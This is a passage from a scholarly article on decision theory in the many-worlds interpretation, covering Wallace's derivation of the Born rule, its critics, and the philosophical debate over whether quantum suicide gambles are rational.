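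√(1/3)|X⟩|prize⟩ + √(1/3)|Y⟩|prize⟩ + √(1/3)|down⟩|no prize⟩

The successor keeps the prize in both new branches and so doesn't care about the extra measurement. C is therefore as good as C with the extra measurement. That version of C has the same pattern as D, so the agent must be indifferent between C and D.

Wallace generalises this into the equivalence lemma, under which an agent is indifferent between any two acts that give each reward the same total weight. The proof works even when the weights aren't simple fractions. It divides each branch of the first act in the same proportions as the second act's branches with that reward, then divides the second act's branches in the proportions of the first's. The pieces match one for one, and erasure removes any remaining difference between them.

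By the nullity lemma, an agent can be indifferent to what happens in a set of branches only if those branches have zero weight. Suppose an agent did not care about some branches with a total weight of 0.3. The agent would then not care about a part of them with a weight of 0.25 and, since only weights matter, would not care about any other branches with that weight either. But an act can divide the agent's whole future into four parts of weight 0.25, so the agent would care about nothing. This contradicts the assumption that the agent prefers some rewards to others.

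The dominance lemma covers acts with only two possible rewards, one better than the other. The agent must prefer the act that gives the better reward more weight. Suppose the first act gives it a weight of 0.8 and the second gives it 0.5. We can then divide the future into parts with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Both acts give the better reward in the first part and the worse one in the last. In the middle part, only the first act gives the better reward, so the agent's successor there prefers that act, and no other successor prefers the second. By diachronic consistency, the agent prefers the first act too.

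The rest of the derivation constructs utilities as ordinary decision theory does, but with weights in place of probabilities. The continuity axioms guarantee that any reward between the best and the worst is as good as a gamble that gives the best reward with some weight and the worst with the remaining weight. If the worst reward has a utility of 0 and the best has 100, a reward equivalent to a gamble with a weight of 0.8 on the best has a utility of 80.

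Now take an act that gives the best reward with a weight of 0.2, this middle reward with a weight of 0.5, and the worst with a weight of 0.3. The successors who have the middle reward would be equally happy to exchange it for the gamble that defines its utility. That moves a weight of 0.4 to the best reward and 0.1 to the worst. The best reward now has a total weight of 0.6, so the act has a utility of 60, which is also the weighted sum:

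0.2 × 100 + 0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 0 = 60

Every act reduces in this way to a single weight on the best reward, and the agent must prefer the act with the greater weight. Wallace calls this result the Born rule theorem.

### The standing example

If destruction counts as the worst reward, the theorem implies that the agent in the standing example should decline the gamble. Accepting gives the best outcome a weight of 0.5. Declining is worth 80, which makes it as good as a gamble that gives the best outcome a weight of 0.8, and the dominance lemma ranks the gamble with the larger weight higher.

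An agent who believes in collapse and faces the same odds makes the same comparison using probabilities, and Wallace points out that nobody could tell the two agents apart by their choices.

The theorem does not determine how much an agent values survival. If the safe outcome were worth only 40, the agent would accept in either case. Wallace noted in 2002 that decision theory, in this narrow sense, can only class a reckless preference as unusual, not irrational. The theorem does rule out becoming more willing to take the gamble because other branches exist.

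### Caring about branches

In ordinary decision theory, probabilities describe how uncertain an agent is. Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, argued that a believer in many worlds has nothing to be uncertain about before a measurement. Wallace thought at the time that such a person should still feel uncertain, and that Deutsch's argument needed this.

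Greaves thought the theorem didn't require the agent to be uncertain about her future. On her view, an Everettian has the same reasons to care about all her futures that other people have to care about the one future they expect. The numbers in the theorem then measure how much she cares about each future branch. Before the standing gamble, the agent would give half of her concern to the branches with the prize and half to the branches with destruction.

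Greaves found measurement neutrality much harder to justify on her reading, which does without uncertainty. Two ways of carrying out the same measurement can produce different patterns of branching, and someone dividing their concern among branches might reasonably want to know about the difference. She concluded that Everettians should accept, as a basic principle, that they ought to act as if the Born rule were true. On this view, Deutsch and Wallace's work shows that the principle is coherent but doesn't prove that a dissenter must adopt it. Wallace's later proof derives measurement neutrality, but only for someone who accepts branching indifference and erasure.

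Greaves's caring interpretation also makes the survivors' average look strange. To value the standing gamble at 100, the agent must give all her concern to the branches where she wins. Her concern for those successors would double because she dies elsewhere, although their lives are no different. But the interpretation doesn't settle the matter. The usual reason to care about a future is that one will be in it, and an agent who will be absent from a branch could deny having that reason.

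### Mandolesi's examination of the proof

André Mandolesi, a mathematician at the Federal University of Bahia, examined the argument in two papers. In *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2017), a revision of work from 2015, he checked the mathematics, found it mostly correct, and thought the errors could probably be fixed. He judged microstate indifference unnecessary. He also added an axiom that the agent prefers at least one act to another, because any set of weights would work equally well for an agent indifferent to everything.

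The most important error is in the nullity lemma. Wallace assumes that an agent who does not care what happens in each of several sets of branches does not care what happens in all of them together. In ordinary decision theory, the proof of this combines one act in the first set with a different act in the second. But quantum acts in different branches have to be parts of a single physical transformation that keeps the branches distinct, so the combined act may not exist. Mandolesi solves this by defining the branches an agent may ignore as those with zero weight, arguing that the agent has no future selves there.

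He also doubted that the theorem shows that weights are probabilities. A teacher who counts one test more than another toward the final grade does not think that test is more likely to take place. The example fits Greaves's interpretation, in which weights measure importance.

Mandolesi (2018), in a second paper under the same title, questioned the axioms themselves and listed 17 problems. One is that erasure conflicts with a background condition of the proof, that branches never merge. Wallace justifies that condition by pointing to the records of each branch's history in the environment, but erasure requires every trace of those records to disappear. Mandolesi argues that requiring the final states to be only almost identical doesn't resolve the conflict, because even a tiny difference between two quantum states can amount to an additional world of very low weight, and nobody is entitled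 to ignore such a world before proving that weight matters.

A similar circularity affects the branches. Physicists usually justify the approximations in decoherence by treating components of very low weight as very improbable. Mandolesi argues that Wallace cannot do this, because his proof needs well-behaved branches before it can link weight to probability.

Mandolesi also finds the word "reward" ambiguous. If it means something like cash, an extra measurement leaves it unchanged, but an agent might still care about the measurement. If it means everything the agent cares about, branching leaves the reward unchanged only if the agent is already indifferent to branching, so the justification for branching indifference assumes its conclusion.

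His objection to diachronic consistency uses three bets on electrons with equal amplitudes:

- Bet A pays $1,000 for "up" and costs $100 for "down".
- Bet B pays $1,000 for "up" and nothing for "down".
- Bet C starts with bet B, and the successors who see "down" then take bet A.

Suppose the agent would rather take bet A than do nothing. The successors who lose bet B then want to take bet A, so diachronic consistency requires the agent to prefer C to B. This makes sense if branches are compared by weight, since C raises the weight of the $1,000 branches from 0.5 to 0.75 while losing $100 in the remaining 0.25. But B already has branches with $1,000 and none where the agent loses money. Someone who does not think that one set of branches can be larger or more important than another has no reason to accept the $100 loss for more $1,000 branches. Mandolesi argues that many-worlds physics alone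 does not require a person to compare branches by size or importance.

The example shows that the axiom already assumes something about how branches in different places combine, and Wallace's remarks about planning over time do not justify that assumption. It does not show that preferring C is a mistake. Mandolesi concluded that the axioms are too doubtful to count as requirements of rationality. Greaves's position remains available, and someone who adopts the Born rule without a proof will still decline the standing gamble.

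### A branch with no future self

Applying the theorem to the standing example meant treating destruction as a reward like any other. As they stand, Wallace's axioms do not allow this:

- Reward availability requires that the agent's successors can always receive any reward. Nobody can give a dead person the outcome worth 100.
- Erasure relies on successors who discard the record of the result. In the branch with destruction, no successor is there to do it.
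- Diachronic consistency compares the agent's present preferences with those of a future self in each branch. A dead agent has no preferences.

The nullity lemma has a related problem. Wallace says that an agent can be indifferent to a branch only if it contains no future selves, which he equates with the branch having zero weight. Mandolesi's alternative definition also equates the two. But a branch in which the agent has died contains no future self and can still have a weight of 0.5. Weight-respecting and survivor-only agents disagree about whether an agent may ignore such a branch, so the definition cannot be used to decide between them.

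Deutsch's original proof also can't handle a payoff of death, because it requires a player who can receive a second payoff after the first and a banker whose gains are the player's losses. Wallace's 2002 paper mentions a similar difficulty in a footnote. Decision theorists often assume that a state of the world has value only through the consequences that a bet attaches to it. The philosopher James Joyce had objected that no choice of consequences could make "the Earth is destroyed" a harmless state. Wallace replied that the states in his paper were mostly the readings of measuring devices, for which the assumption is much more reasonable.

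Some of these gaps are easy to close. The agent can set up a machine beforehand to wipe the record in every branch, so erasure does not need a living successor. The agent can also have preferences now about branches in which it will be dead, just as people make wills because they care about what happens after they die. The proof could therefore use the agent's present preferences over final states wherever no future self exists.

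With these changes, the argument from equal weights works again, so the agent should be indifferent between a gamble that kills them on "down" and one that kills them on "up". Survivor-only values give the same result, because the survivors' average is 100 for both gambles. They conflict instead with the dominance lemma, which implies that more weight on survival is better.

That lemma can also be repaired by applying diachronic consistency before anyone dies. Suppose the agent's future divides into three parts with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with a living successor in each. One plan gives the outcome worth 100 in the first two parts and destroys the agent in the third. The other gives that outcome only in the first part and destroys the agent in the other two. The successor in the second part would rather live than die, so diachronic consistency requires the agent to prefer the first plan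 from the start, even though the survivors' average is 100 under both.

This argument covers any device that acts after the measurement, however quickly. The successor may not have time to form a thought, but Wallace's theory concerns the preferences an agent would have if offered a choice, not only those they consciously consider. The argument does not cover a death at the exact moment of branching.

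A different example covers that case as well. Suppose a harmless measurement first divides the agent's future into two halves. In one half, the successor has an outcome worth 10 and no further choice. In the other, the successor can choose between the safe outcome, worth 80, and the standing gamble. If the agent plans for the safe outcome, the average over all successors is

0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 10 = 45

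If the agent plans for the gamble, the winners have a weight of 0.25, the successors with 10 have a weight of 0.5, and destruction has the remaining 0.25. The survivors' average is

(0.25 × 100 + 0.5 × 10) / 0.75 = 40

So a survivor-only agent wants the safe outcome at the start. But after the first measurement, the successor who has the choice compares 100 with 80 and wants the gamble, while the other successor is unaffected. This violates diachronic consistency, even though both successors are alive when they form their preferences, and regardless of how suddenly the gamble kills. An agent with weight-respecting values avoids this conflict because they value the gamble at 50 and the safe outcome at 80 both before and after the first measurement.

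Survivor-only values also violate solution continuity, which does not mention future selves. A survivor-only agent prefers the safe outcome to certain death. But if the deadly act also leaves a branch with a weight of one in a billion where the agent wins, the survivors' average jumps to 100 and the preference reverses, as it would for any smaller weight above zero. Wallace would object that no real agent can tell two such similar acts apart. Mandolesi would answer that a branch of tiny weight is still a whole world, and that treating it as negligible assumes that weight matters.

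The repaired argument therefore depends mainly on diachronic consistency, and Wallace's case for that axiom is weaker for lethal gambles than for other choices. He argues that conflict between an agent and their successors would make action impossible because branching never stops. But choices that put a large share of the agent's weight at risk of death are rare, so someone whose preferences conflicted only in those choices could still plan the rest of their life. They would resemble a person who sends a copy to do a dangerous job, whom Wallace calls callous rather than irrational. Rejecting the axiom for this reason would leave the theorem unproved for lethal gambles, but a reason to accept such a gamble would still require a separate argument that branches without survivors do not count.

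## 2000 to 2025: whether branches without survivors count

Two philosophers named Lewis supplied an argument of that kind, although neither recommended the gamble. Peter Lewis (2000), in *What is it like to be Schrödinger's cat?*, offered it as an objection to theories like Everett's. He started from the physicist Erwin Schrödinger's thought experiment, in which the decay of a radioactive atom would kill a cat in a closed box. In Lewis's version, a person can join the cat for an hour, during which the atom has a 50% chance of decaying. Anyone who refuses runs a significant risk of a punishment that is bad but not life-threatening. This is the standing example if leaving the box unharmed is worth 100, death is worth 0, and refusing is worth 80 after allowing for the risk of punishment.

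Lewis argued against the many-minds interpretation, a version of Everett's theory in which an observer's mind develops into several successors, but he thought the argument applied to many worlds too. These theories imply that people should weigh the good and bad results for their successors. Someone who gets into the box has only one successor, who comes out unharmed, so the theories seem to imply that people should get in, which Lewis thought absurd.

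Lewis thought that weights still matter in general. A person who stays outside and bets on the cat will have one successor who wins and another who loses, so that person should use the ordinary odds. For the person inside, Lewis rescaled the weights of the outcomes with successors to add up to 1, which raises the chance of survival from 50% to 100%. He saw no conflict between the two figures, because each is a subjective probability for a particular observer. Wilson (2020), in *Quantum Immortality and Non-Classical Logic*, follows Lewis in giving a subjective probability of 1 to surviving any number of rounds, and doesn't count the worlds in which the observer is dead.

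### David Lewis's warning

David Lewis reached a similar conclusion in *How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?*, a lecture given in Canberra in June 2001 and printed in 2004. He held that an Everettian should divide their expectations among future experiences in proportion to weight. He argued that nobody should expect the experience of being dead to any degree, "because there is no such experience". All of a person's expectations therefore go to the branches where they survive.

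He found this conclusion terrifying, because it implies quantum immortality but does not guarantee the survivor's health. Suppose an accident kills someone in branches with 90% of the weight, seriously injures them in 9% and leaves them unharmed in 1%. If only the branches with survivors count, the chance of serious injury is 90%. Injuries would also accumulate from one danger to the next, so the person would remain close to death without ever dying.

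So even survivor-only values give no reason to take such a risk. If serious injury is worth 5 and escaping unharmed is worth 100, the survivors' average for the accident is

(0.09 × 5 + 0.01 × 100) / 0.10 = 14.5

which is far below the 80 of staying safe. Lewis himself rejected many worlds, mainly because of its difficulties with probability. He did not treat the prospect of endless survival as evidence against it, since a reason to wish a theory false is not a reason to believe it false.

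The philosopher István Aranyosi later argued that this frightening future does not follow even from Lewis's premises. He thought that most of the weight among branches where a person is still aware belongs to futures in which the person either never becomes very ill or lives forever but is almost always unconscious.

Lewis's premise about expectation is also less obvious than it sounds. *Expecting Immortality* (2007), a blog post about the lecture, suggests that a person might have a negative expectation, which means not expecting any further experiences. It imagines someone who divides in two like an amoeba, with one of the two successors then dying. If that successor is awake for a moment before dying, the original person should assign some of their expectation to a brief experience followed by nothing. If the successor never wakes, there seems to be nothing to anticipate on that side.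 The post leaves open whether expectations can extend to a branch with no experience.

### Papineau's two premises

Papineau replied to Peter Lewis in 2003 by asking which outcomes a believer in many minds should count. Lewis's argument needs the first of these premises:

- **Premise I:** weigh the good and bad results for one's successors in proportion to their probability.
- **Premise II:** weigh good and bad outcomes in proportion to their probability, whether or not a successor is there to experience them.

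The premises give the same value whenever the person has a successor in every branch. They differ for the box, where premise I gives 100 and premise II gives 50. A person who adopts premise II behaves like someone who believes in collapse, and stays out of the box. The physics does not require premise I, so Papineau looked for a reason to prefer it.

One possible reason to leave out branches without survivors is hedonism, the view that only experiences have value. On this view, a branch in which someone has no experiences contains nothing good or bad for them. Papineau answered that people can sensibly care about things nobody will experience, such as whether a secret garden flourishes after its owner's death. He also pointed out that choices depend on comparisons. A future without experiences is worth less than one with valuable experiences, and that difference is enough to compare the choices.

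Hedonism would also justify the gamble for someone who believes in a single world. If death had no value either way and could be left out for that reason, the box would offer them a 50% chance of something good and a 50% chance of something that didn't count, so they should get in. Nobody accepts that reasoning about an ordinary coin toss, which suggests that hedonism isn't what makes the quantum case seem special.

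Papineau called the rescaling of probabilities premature. A rational person's subjective probabilities should match the objective ones, and he took the relevant objective probabilities to be those that hold in the person's branch when they decide, when survival has a probability of 50%.

Papineau's answer is weaker against someone who doubts that branch weights are objective probabilities. O'Brien objects in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* that if many worlds is true, every outcome happens and there are only weights, so the dispute is about how those weights should guide a person facing death. Papineau's answer still shows that Lewis needed an argument for rescaling, and a survivor's certainty afterwards does not supply one.

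Premise I would also follow if the branch in which the person dies did not exist. Some versions of the many-minds view come close to this. A quantum state can be divided in many ways, most of which correspond to nothing people would recognise. On these versions, conscious minds determine which divisions count as branches, so there is arguably no branch without a mind. Papineau accepted that someone who believed this would have no reason to stay out of the box, but Lewis had not relied on this view. In the many-worlds interpretation, decoherence separates the branches whether or not anyone observes them.

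Even the mind-dependent view would remove a branch only if no observers remained in it, so the branch in which the person in the box dies would still count if other people were alive to observe it. Papineau remarked that a theory would hardly be reassuring if it gave people a reason to stay out of the box but implied no danger in actions that would probably destroy all sentient life.

He also thought that if the theory really implied that we should ignore mortal danger, this would count against it. He reasoned that our fear of death evolved because it served our ancestors' interests, so we should doubt a theory on which fearlessness would have served them better. But natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants, whether or not they serve the individual's own interests. In a branching world, creatures that ignored mortal danger would leave descendants in branches with little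 weight, so caution would still spread.

### What the survivors gain

Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, traces the mistake to a confusion between an amount and a share. He uses "measure" for the amount of consciousness that a person has across all branches, and assumes that it is proportional to branch weight wherever the person is alive. The "effective probability" of an outcome is the measure of those who see it divided by the total measure. Setting the person's original measure at 1, we can compare a harmless spin measurement with one that kills on "down":

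| | Harmless measurement | Lethal measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Measure in "up" branches | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Measure in "down" branches | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total measure afterwards | 1 | 0.5 |
| Effective probability of "up" | 0.5 | 1 |

In everyday measurements the total measure stays the same, so nobody has to distinguish measure from effective probability. In the lethal case, the effective probability of "up" rises to 1 only because the total measure falls. The measure in the "up" branches is 0.5 either way. Mallah argues that, for practical purposes, losing half of one's measure is equivalent to a 50% chance of death.

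He supports this with a version of the experiment in which death takes several minutes. During that time, half of the person's measure belongs to unharmed successors and half to dying ones, and the experiment is plainly a disaster. When the dying successors are gone, nothing passes from them to the others. If death is instantaneous instead, the survivors are physically identical to those in the slow version, so the outcome is no better.

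The same reasoning applies without quantum mechanics. In a large enough universe, many planets would contain people almost exactly like a given experimenter. If they all took the same 50% risk of death, half would die. The survivors would not benefit from the other deaths, and no one would say that the experimenters had lost nothing because some of them were still alive.

The philosopher Paul Tappenden had defended Peter Lewis's side in 2004, arguing that the weights a person uses for their own expectations may differ from branch weights when death is possible, even if the two agree when it is not. Mallah thinks this would make sense only if a person's total consciousness stayed constant, so that a death in one branch increased the amount in another. But branches do not influence each other, and a survivor's brain is the same whatever happened in other branches.

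Mallah also considers what would follow if the "up" branch alone contained as much consciousness as the person had before the measurement. The "down" branch would contain the same amount, so a harmless measurement would double the total. Every spin measurement would create about as much new conscious life as having a child. People would also have far more measure later in life than earlier, so they should be surprised not to find themselves very old.

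Mallah uses a similar argument against David Lewis's prediction of endless survival. If people lived forever and their measure did not decrease enough over time, almost all of it would belong to times far beyond a normal human lifespan. We find ourselves within a normal lifespan, so he concludes that we are not immortal in this sense. The argument assumes that people should reason as if their present moment were a random sample from all the moments of their lives, weighted by measure. Someone who rejects that assumption can still accept his point about what the survivors gain.

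For choices, Mallah proposes a utility function that adds up measure multiplied by quality of life:

U = Σᵢ Σₚ mᵢₚ qᵢₚ

Here mᵢₚ is the measure of person p in branch i, and qᵢₚ is how much the agent values each unit of that person's life there. A dead person contributes nothing, because their measure is zero. If q is 100 for the winner and 80 for someone who declines, the standing gamble is worth 50 and declining is worth 80. Unlike ordinary utilities, q needs a meaningful zero point, the level at which being alive is no better than having no experience. Adding 1,000 to every q could change the agent's choices, because it would make each unit of measure more valuable.

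Mallah does not think that rationality requires this formula, since he holds that utility functions depend on what people want and cannot be correct or incorrect. But he reports talking to many people who accepted the quantum suicide argument, and he concluded that all of them wanted more measure and did not realise that they would lose it. His reading of these informal conversations suggests that many defenders of the argument misunderstand what it involves, but it does not rule out that someone could understand the loss and be indifferent to it.

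Such a person could point out that nobody experiences the loss, since people cannot sense the weight of their branch. Mallah's argument shows that the survivors have not gained from the deaths, but it takes a further judgement to say that it is bad for a person when there is less of them.

### Wallace and Carroll on absent selves

Several leading Everettians have judged that branches without survivors count, without claiming to prove it. Vaidman wrote in 2001 that the large weight of the worlds with dead successors is a good reason not to take part in such a gamble. He admitted that his principle about probability is harder to establish when death is instant, but he considered it natural to apply the principle there too, since it holds in so many other situations. Deutsch observed that the opposite view needs the extra assumption that a decision-maker should ignore the histories they are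 absent from, and he guessed that this assumption was false.

In *The Emergent Multiverse*, Wallace found the reasons for expecting to survive quantum suicide unconvincing. Like Papineau, he argued that if people should not expect death because they cannot experience it, nobody should expect to die in a single world either. He also argued from the book's decision theory, under which anyone who prefers certain life to certain death should prefer life in the branches with more weight. He conceded that his objections were not decisive, because death is philosophically complicated.

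O'Brien thinks the comparison with a single world misses what is special about many worlds. A person who dies in a single world has no successor, whereas a person who enters the quantum gamble is certain to have one. On Parfit's account, that successor's memories and character continue the person's life without a break. O'Brien describes this as a failure to divide rather than an end, since the person has one successor instead of the two they would normally have had.

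Calling the death a mere failure to divide makes it sound like missing a chance to gain a second life. That description fits a case where a machine copies a person and each copy is as substantial as the original. But in quantum branching, the survivor has half of the original weight whether or not the other successor lives. Anyone who still uses the description has to explain why a successful division, as in a harmless measurement, does not count as gaining an extra person.

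Carroll's popular book *Something Deeply Hidden* (2019) discusses the issue without relying on a theorem. Many people find the prospect of sudden oblivion upsetting, apart from the grief it would cause others. An Everettian regards all future branches as equally real, so the branch in which a person dies is as much a part of that person's future as the one in which they survive. Carroll compares the gamble to an even bet that loses a dollar in one branch and wins a million in another. After the split, the winner and the loser are different people, and the winner's gain does not compensate the loser. Likewise, the survivor's existence does not compensate the successor who dies.

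If gains in one branch could never outweigh losses in another, people could accept no risk of death for any benefit. A weight-respecting agent does accept the standing gamble when survival has a weight of 0.9. Carroll's comparison therefore challenges only the idea that one successor's death is no loss if another survives. It does not establish the weighted sum as the right rule for trading off successors' interests.

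### Two questions about the future

In defending the expectation of survival, O'Brien first separates two questions that people can mean by "What should I expect?" The first is what will happen in the future, and the second is in which futures a person should expect to find themselves. He agrees that the Born rule answers the first question, even for life and death. The second is conditional on the person having successors somewhere. It concerns what those successors should expect to experience, so only branches with successors bear on the answer.

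He compares it with asking what sort of home someone could provide if they had a child. The answer depends on where they would live and what they would earn in futures with a child. They leave the childless futures out rather than giving them a value of zero. O'Brien thinks David Lewis was treating branches without survivors in this way. Papineau had complained in 2004 that Lewis was changing the Born rule in cases of death for no good reason, but on O'Brien's reading, Lewis was answering a different question.

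O'Brien also narrows premise I. The people he defends consider only living successors when they assess value that comes from personal experience. They can still care about bereaved relatives or Papineau's garden in branches where they are dead. This removes the objection that they must be indifferent to everything after their deaths. It also means the argument fails for anyone whose death would matter to people they care about.

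The two questions are distinct, but that does not show that the second is the one to ask when choosing. Knowing what sort of home one could give a child doesn't settle whether to have a child. A surgeon might truthfully say that every patient who survives an operation makes a full recovery, but someone deciding whether to have the operation also needs to know how many patients survive.

O'Brien could reply that a surgical patient might have no future, whereas the quantum gambler certainly has a successor. If all that matters is having some successor whose experiences are good, the survival rate is irrelevant. O'Brien acknowledges that this is a claim about value. He argues that the dispute is about which question it is rational to care about, and that neither physics nor the Deutsch–Wallace theorem can settle it.

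He thinks the theorem can't decide the matter because it takes the set of possible rewards as given. People with survivor-only values deny that oblivion belongs in that set when they consider their own experiences. The theorem's defenders could add an axiom that includes oblivion, but O'Brien considers such an axiom arbitrary. It isn't needed to derive the Born rule for ordinary measurements, and it would add a fact about which values are rational to a theory that many people like because it contains little besides a quantum state.

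He is also not persuaded by Papineau's point that premise II agrees with ordinary thinking. Many worlds radically changes our picture of reality, so he would be surprised if it didn't change how people should choose. Another objection is that people with survivor-only values would usually get themselves killed. He replies that this assumes they want to survive in as much of the future as possible, rather than in at least some of it.

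### Testing the survivors' average

The theorem may start too late, but we can still ask whether survivor-only values are consistent once someone adopts them. They violated diachronic consistency in the earlier example, where a harmless measurement leaves one successor with 10 and lets the other choose between a safe 80 and the standing gamble. Before the measurement, the agent wants the second successor to stay safe, because the survivors' average is then 45 rather than 40. After the measurement, that successor wants to gamble.

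The average falls because the deaths change how the surviving weight is divided. If nobody gambles, the successor with 10 has half of the surviving weight. If the other successor gambles, it dies in branches with a quarter of the total weight, and the successor with 10 has two-thirds of the surviving weight. After the measurement, the branch with 10 is no longer in the gambling successor's future, so the deaths no longer lower that successor's average.

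This shows that survivor-only agents sometimes care about their chances of survival. Before the measurement, the agent would let the successor gamble only if the weight of survival within that half were more than about 0.64. After the measurement, the successor would accept the gamble at any weight above zero. In the meantime, nobody has learned anything about the gamble or changed how they value the outcomes.

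The disagreement can leave the agent worse off. Suppose that before the measurement, someone offers to lock the gambling machine for a fee that lowers the outcome by 4 in every branch. The successors would then have 76 and 6, an average of 41. The agent expects an average of only 40 if the second successor gambles, so it accepts the offer. Every successor then ends up 4 worse off than if the second one had kept the safe outcome without the lock.

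The result is stranger if the first successor has 100 instead of 10 and the second has a safe outcome worth 80. The survivors' average is then 90, but if the second successor were certain to die, the average would be 100. Counting only survivors therefore ranks a plan that kills the second successor above one that lets both live, although the first gains nothing and the second would much rather have the 80 than die. Mallah's point that survivors do not benefit from deaths elsewhere applies here.

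O'Brien suggests one way to resist a charge of inconsistency. He says it is unclear how to apply diachronic consistency when most of an agent's successors are dead, because the dead have no preferences to be consistent with. But in both of these cases, the successors are alive when they disagree with the earlier agent, and any deaths come later.

A defender could instead reject diachronic consistency. Carroll and O'Brien both hold that successors are different people from one another after a split, and people often want different things. Like someone who sends a copy to do a dangerous job, an agent might accept that their present and future selves will sometimes be in conflict. This position is coherent, but the agent must accept that they might pay to restrain their own successors. It also gives up the idea that made survivor-only values appealing, that a person should simply care about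 what their future selves will experience. The earlier and later agents apply that idea to the same choice and reach opposite answers.

Another possible reply is that the agent should make a plan at the start and stick to it. The successor with the 80 would then decline the gamble, because that was the best plan before the measurement. But this makes the decision depend on a branch that nobody can affect any more. Suppose the first successor had 60 instead of 10. The survivors' average would then be 70 with the safe outcome and about 73 with the gamble, so the best plan would be to gamble, even though the successor making the choice would face the same danger and the same prizes as before.

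There is also no obvious moment at which to start. Branching never stops, so every choice comes after an enormous number of earlier divisions. If the plan goes back a long way, the choice affects only a tiny part of the total weight. Let b be the average value of the survivors in all the other branches. The plan then favours the standing gamble only if

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × b > 80

which requires b to be more than 60. This is an ordinary weighted sum in which death has a value of b. The agent has started by leaving out branches without survivors and ended up treating death as if it were an average life elsewhere. With b at 50, for example, the gamble is worth 75 and the agent declines.

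Planning in advance restores consistency, but it removes the distinguishing feature of survivor-only values, which is that they did not depend on how much weight survival has. It also makes the agent's caution depend on how well people are doing in branches the agent can't observe. A defender of these values could avoid this by choosing a recent starting point, but would need a reason for choosing one moment over another.

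### Facts, rationality and values

Part of the dispute is factual. Someone who thinks that consciousness passes from a dying successor to a living one, or that a death makes the survivors more numerous or more real, is mistaken about what many worlds implies. Someone who thinks that branches exist only where there are minds disagrees with other Everettians about what exists. On David Lewis's account of identity, there is also a further fact about who will die. But the dispute can remain without any of these disagreements, because two people can agree about the quantum state, the weights and what every successor will experience, and still disagree about the box.

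Consistency is a strong but not decisive reason against averaging only over the branches where the agent survives. Wallace's case for diachronic consistency is weaker for rare choices about death, so someone willing to be in conflict with their future selves can still use that average.

The remaining disagreement is about whether it is bad for a person to be absent from a large part of the future, which is a question of values. O'Brien argues that an Everettian who calls survivor-only values irrational must accept either deep facts about identity or facts about which values are rational. An Everettian can avoid both by claiming only that people may care about their future branches in proportion to weight, as Greaves's account allows, without having to prove that everyone must. O'Brien recognises that the matter may come down to preference, and argues from an imagined future that people would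 find survivor-only values easier to live with. Even if they did, that would be a fact about human psychology and would not reduce the danger.

Most people already want to survive in more than a small fraction of future branches, and many-worlds physics gives them no reason to stop wanting this. Even someone who cared only about their own experiences would have to consider that many-worlds may be false, in which case death would leave no successor anywhere.

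## From 2008: other rules for valuing branches

An Everettian may care about future branches in proportion to their weight, but critics of the Deutsch–Wallace argument asked why anyone must. Around 2007, the fiftieth anniversary of Everett's paper, they proposed other rules. They wanted to show that a believer in many worlds could reject the Born rule and still be rational, which would mean the argument had failed. Few of them meant the rules as advice. Wallace replied to the rules one at a time in his 2009 paper. Some of the rules favour accepting the standing gamble, but others would make an agent far more cautious than someone who believes in collapse.

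### Counting branches

Under the oldest rival rule, the agent cares equally about every branch. Neil Graham, a student of the physicist Bryce DeWitt, stated it in 1973, and many people have reinvented it since. Each branch contains a copy of the agent, and no copy can detect the weight of its branch, so there seems to be no reason to favour one copy over another. *Everett and the Born Rule* (2008) argues that this is the only way probability could enter Everett's theory.

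Suppose an agent applies the rule to the standing gamble and counts one branch with the prize and one with destruction. Accepting is worth 50, so the agent declines. Now suppose the winner will go on to make a harmless measurement with nine possible results. Nine of the ten branches then contain the prize, and accepting is worth

(9 × 100 + 1 × 0) / 10 = 90

so the agent accepts. Survival still has a weight of 0.5, and the extra measurement makes no difference to anyone's life. Five results would have been enough, because five branches out of six give a value of about 83. A machine could also make a nine-way measurement in the branches where the agent is dead, which would bring the value down to 10. An agent who counts branches can therefore get either verdict by arranging measurements that affect nobody.

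Wallace used a smaller version of this example, in which one extra measurement raises a prize's value from half of its utility to two-thirds. The agent cares beforehand whether the measurement takes place, but the winner doesn't, so the rule conflicts with Wallace's axioms. His more basic objection is still that branches have no definite number. Bacciagaluppi and Ismael (2015), in *Essay Review*, describe this as his general defence of the axioms, in which agents who violate them rely on artefacts of a simplified model rather than real features of the physical situation.

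Saunders discusses a variant that avoids the extra-measurement trick. It divides the agent's concern equally among the outcomes of each measurement as it happens, so the winner's nine later branches share one half of the concern, and the value of accepting stays at 50. But the variant ignores weight, so the gamble is worth 50 whether it is destruction or survival that has a weight of one in a billion. No laboratory can align its equipment so perfectly that an unwanted spin result has a weight of exactly zero, so a physicist who followed the rule would have to treat practically certain results as even bets. In *The Everett Interpretation* (2021), Saunders adds that the variant would allow signals to travel faster than light.

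Kent (2009), in *One world versus many*, suggests counting successors instead of branches. A measurement with three results leaves the agent with three distinct memory states, however finely a physicist divides up the surroundings, so the agent can claim to have three successors and care about them equally. If one of the three then makes a two-way measurement, its two successors can split its 1/3 share, with 1/6 each, while the other two keep 1/3 each. The proposal has an awkward consequence for lethal gambles, because a dead agent has no memory state. The winner is then the only successor, and accepting is worth 100, as it is for survivor-only values.

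Kent also doubts that impracticality is a strong objection to a rule. He imagines people who live in a computer simulation. Whenever they press a button, the simulators replace their world with an unknown number of copies and write a number in each copy. The people want to treat all the copies equally but can't, because they don't know how many there are. They could treat the written numbers, which happen to add up neatly, as measures of importance, and they may have no other workable rule. They would still have no reason to think that the numbers matter. *Everett and the Born Rule* compares the complexity of real branching to turbulence, which makes a fluid harder to predict, and *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* draws a similar conclusion. If probabilities depended on a count that does not exist, many worlds might have no probabilities at all, and the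 Born rule would not be correct merely because counting had failed.

These are good objections to proving the Born rule by elimination, but they don't make counting usable. Someone who can't say whether the winner will have nine branches or nine trillion has no basis for accepting or declining. Kent replies that weights are imprecise too, since nothing marks exactly where one branch ends and another begins. But that imprecision is presumably tiny and could affect the standing example only if the weight of survival were extremely close to 0.8, whereas a different way of counting can turn 50 into 90 or 10.

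### Branches of equal amplitude

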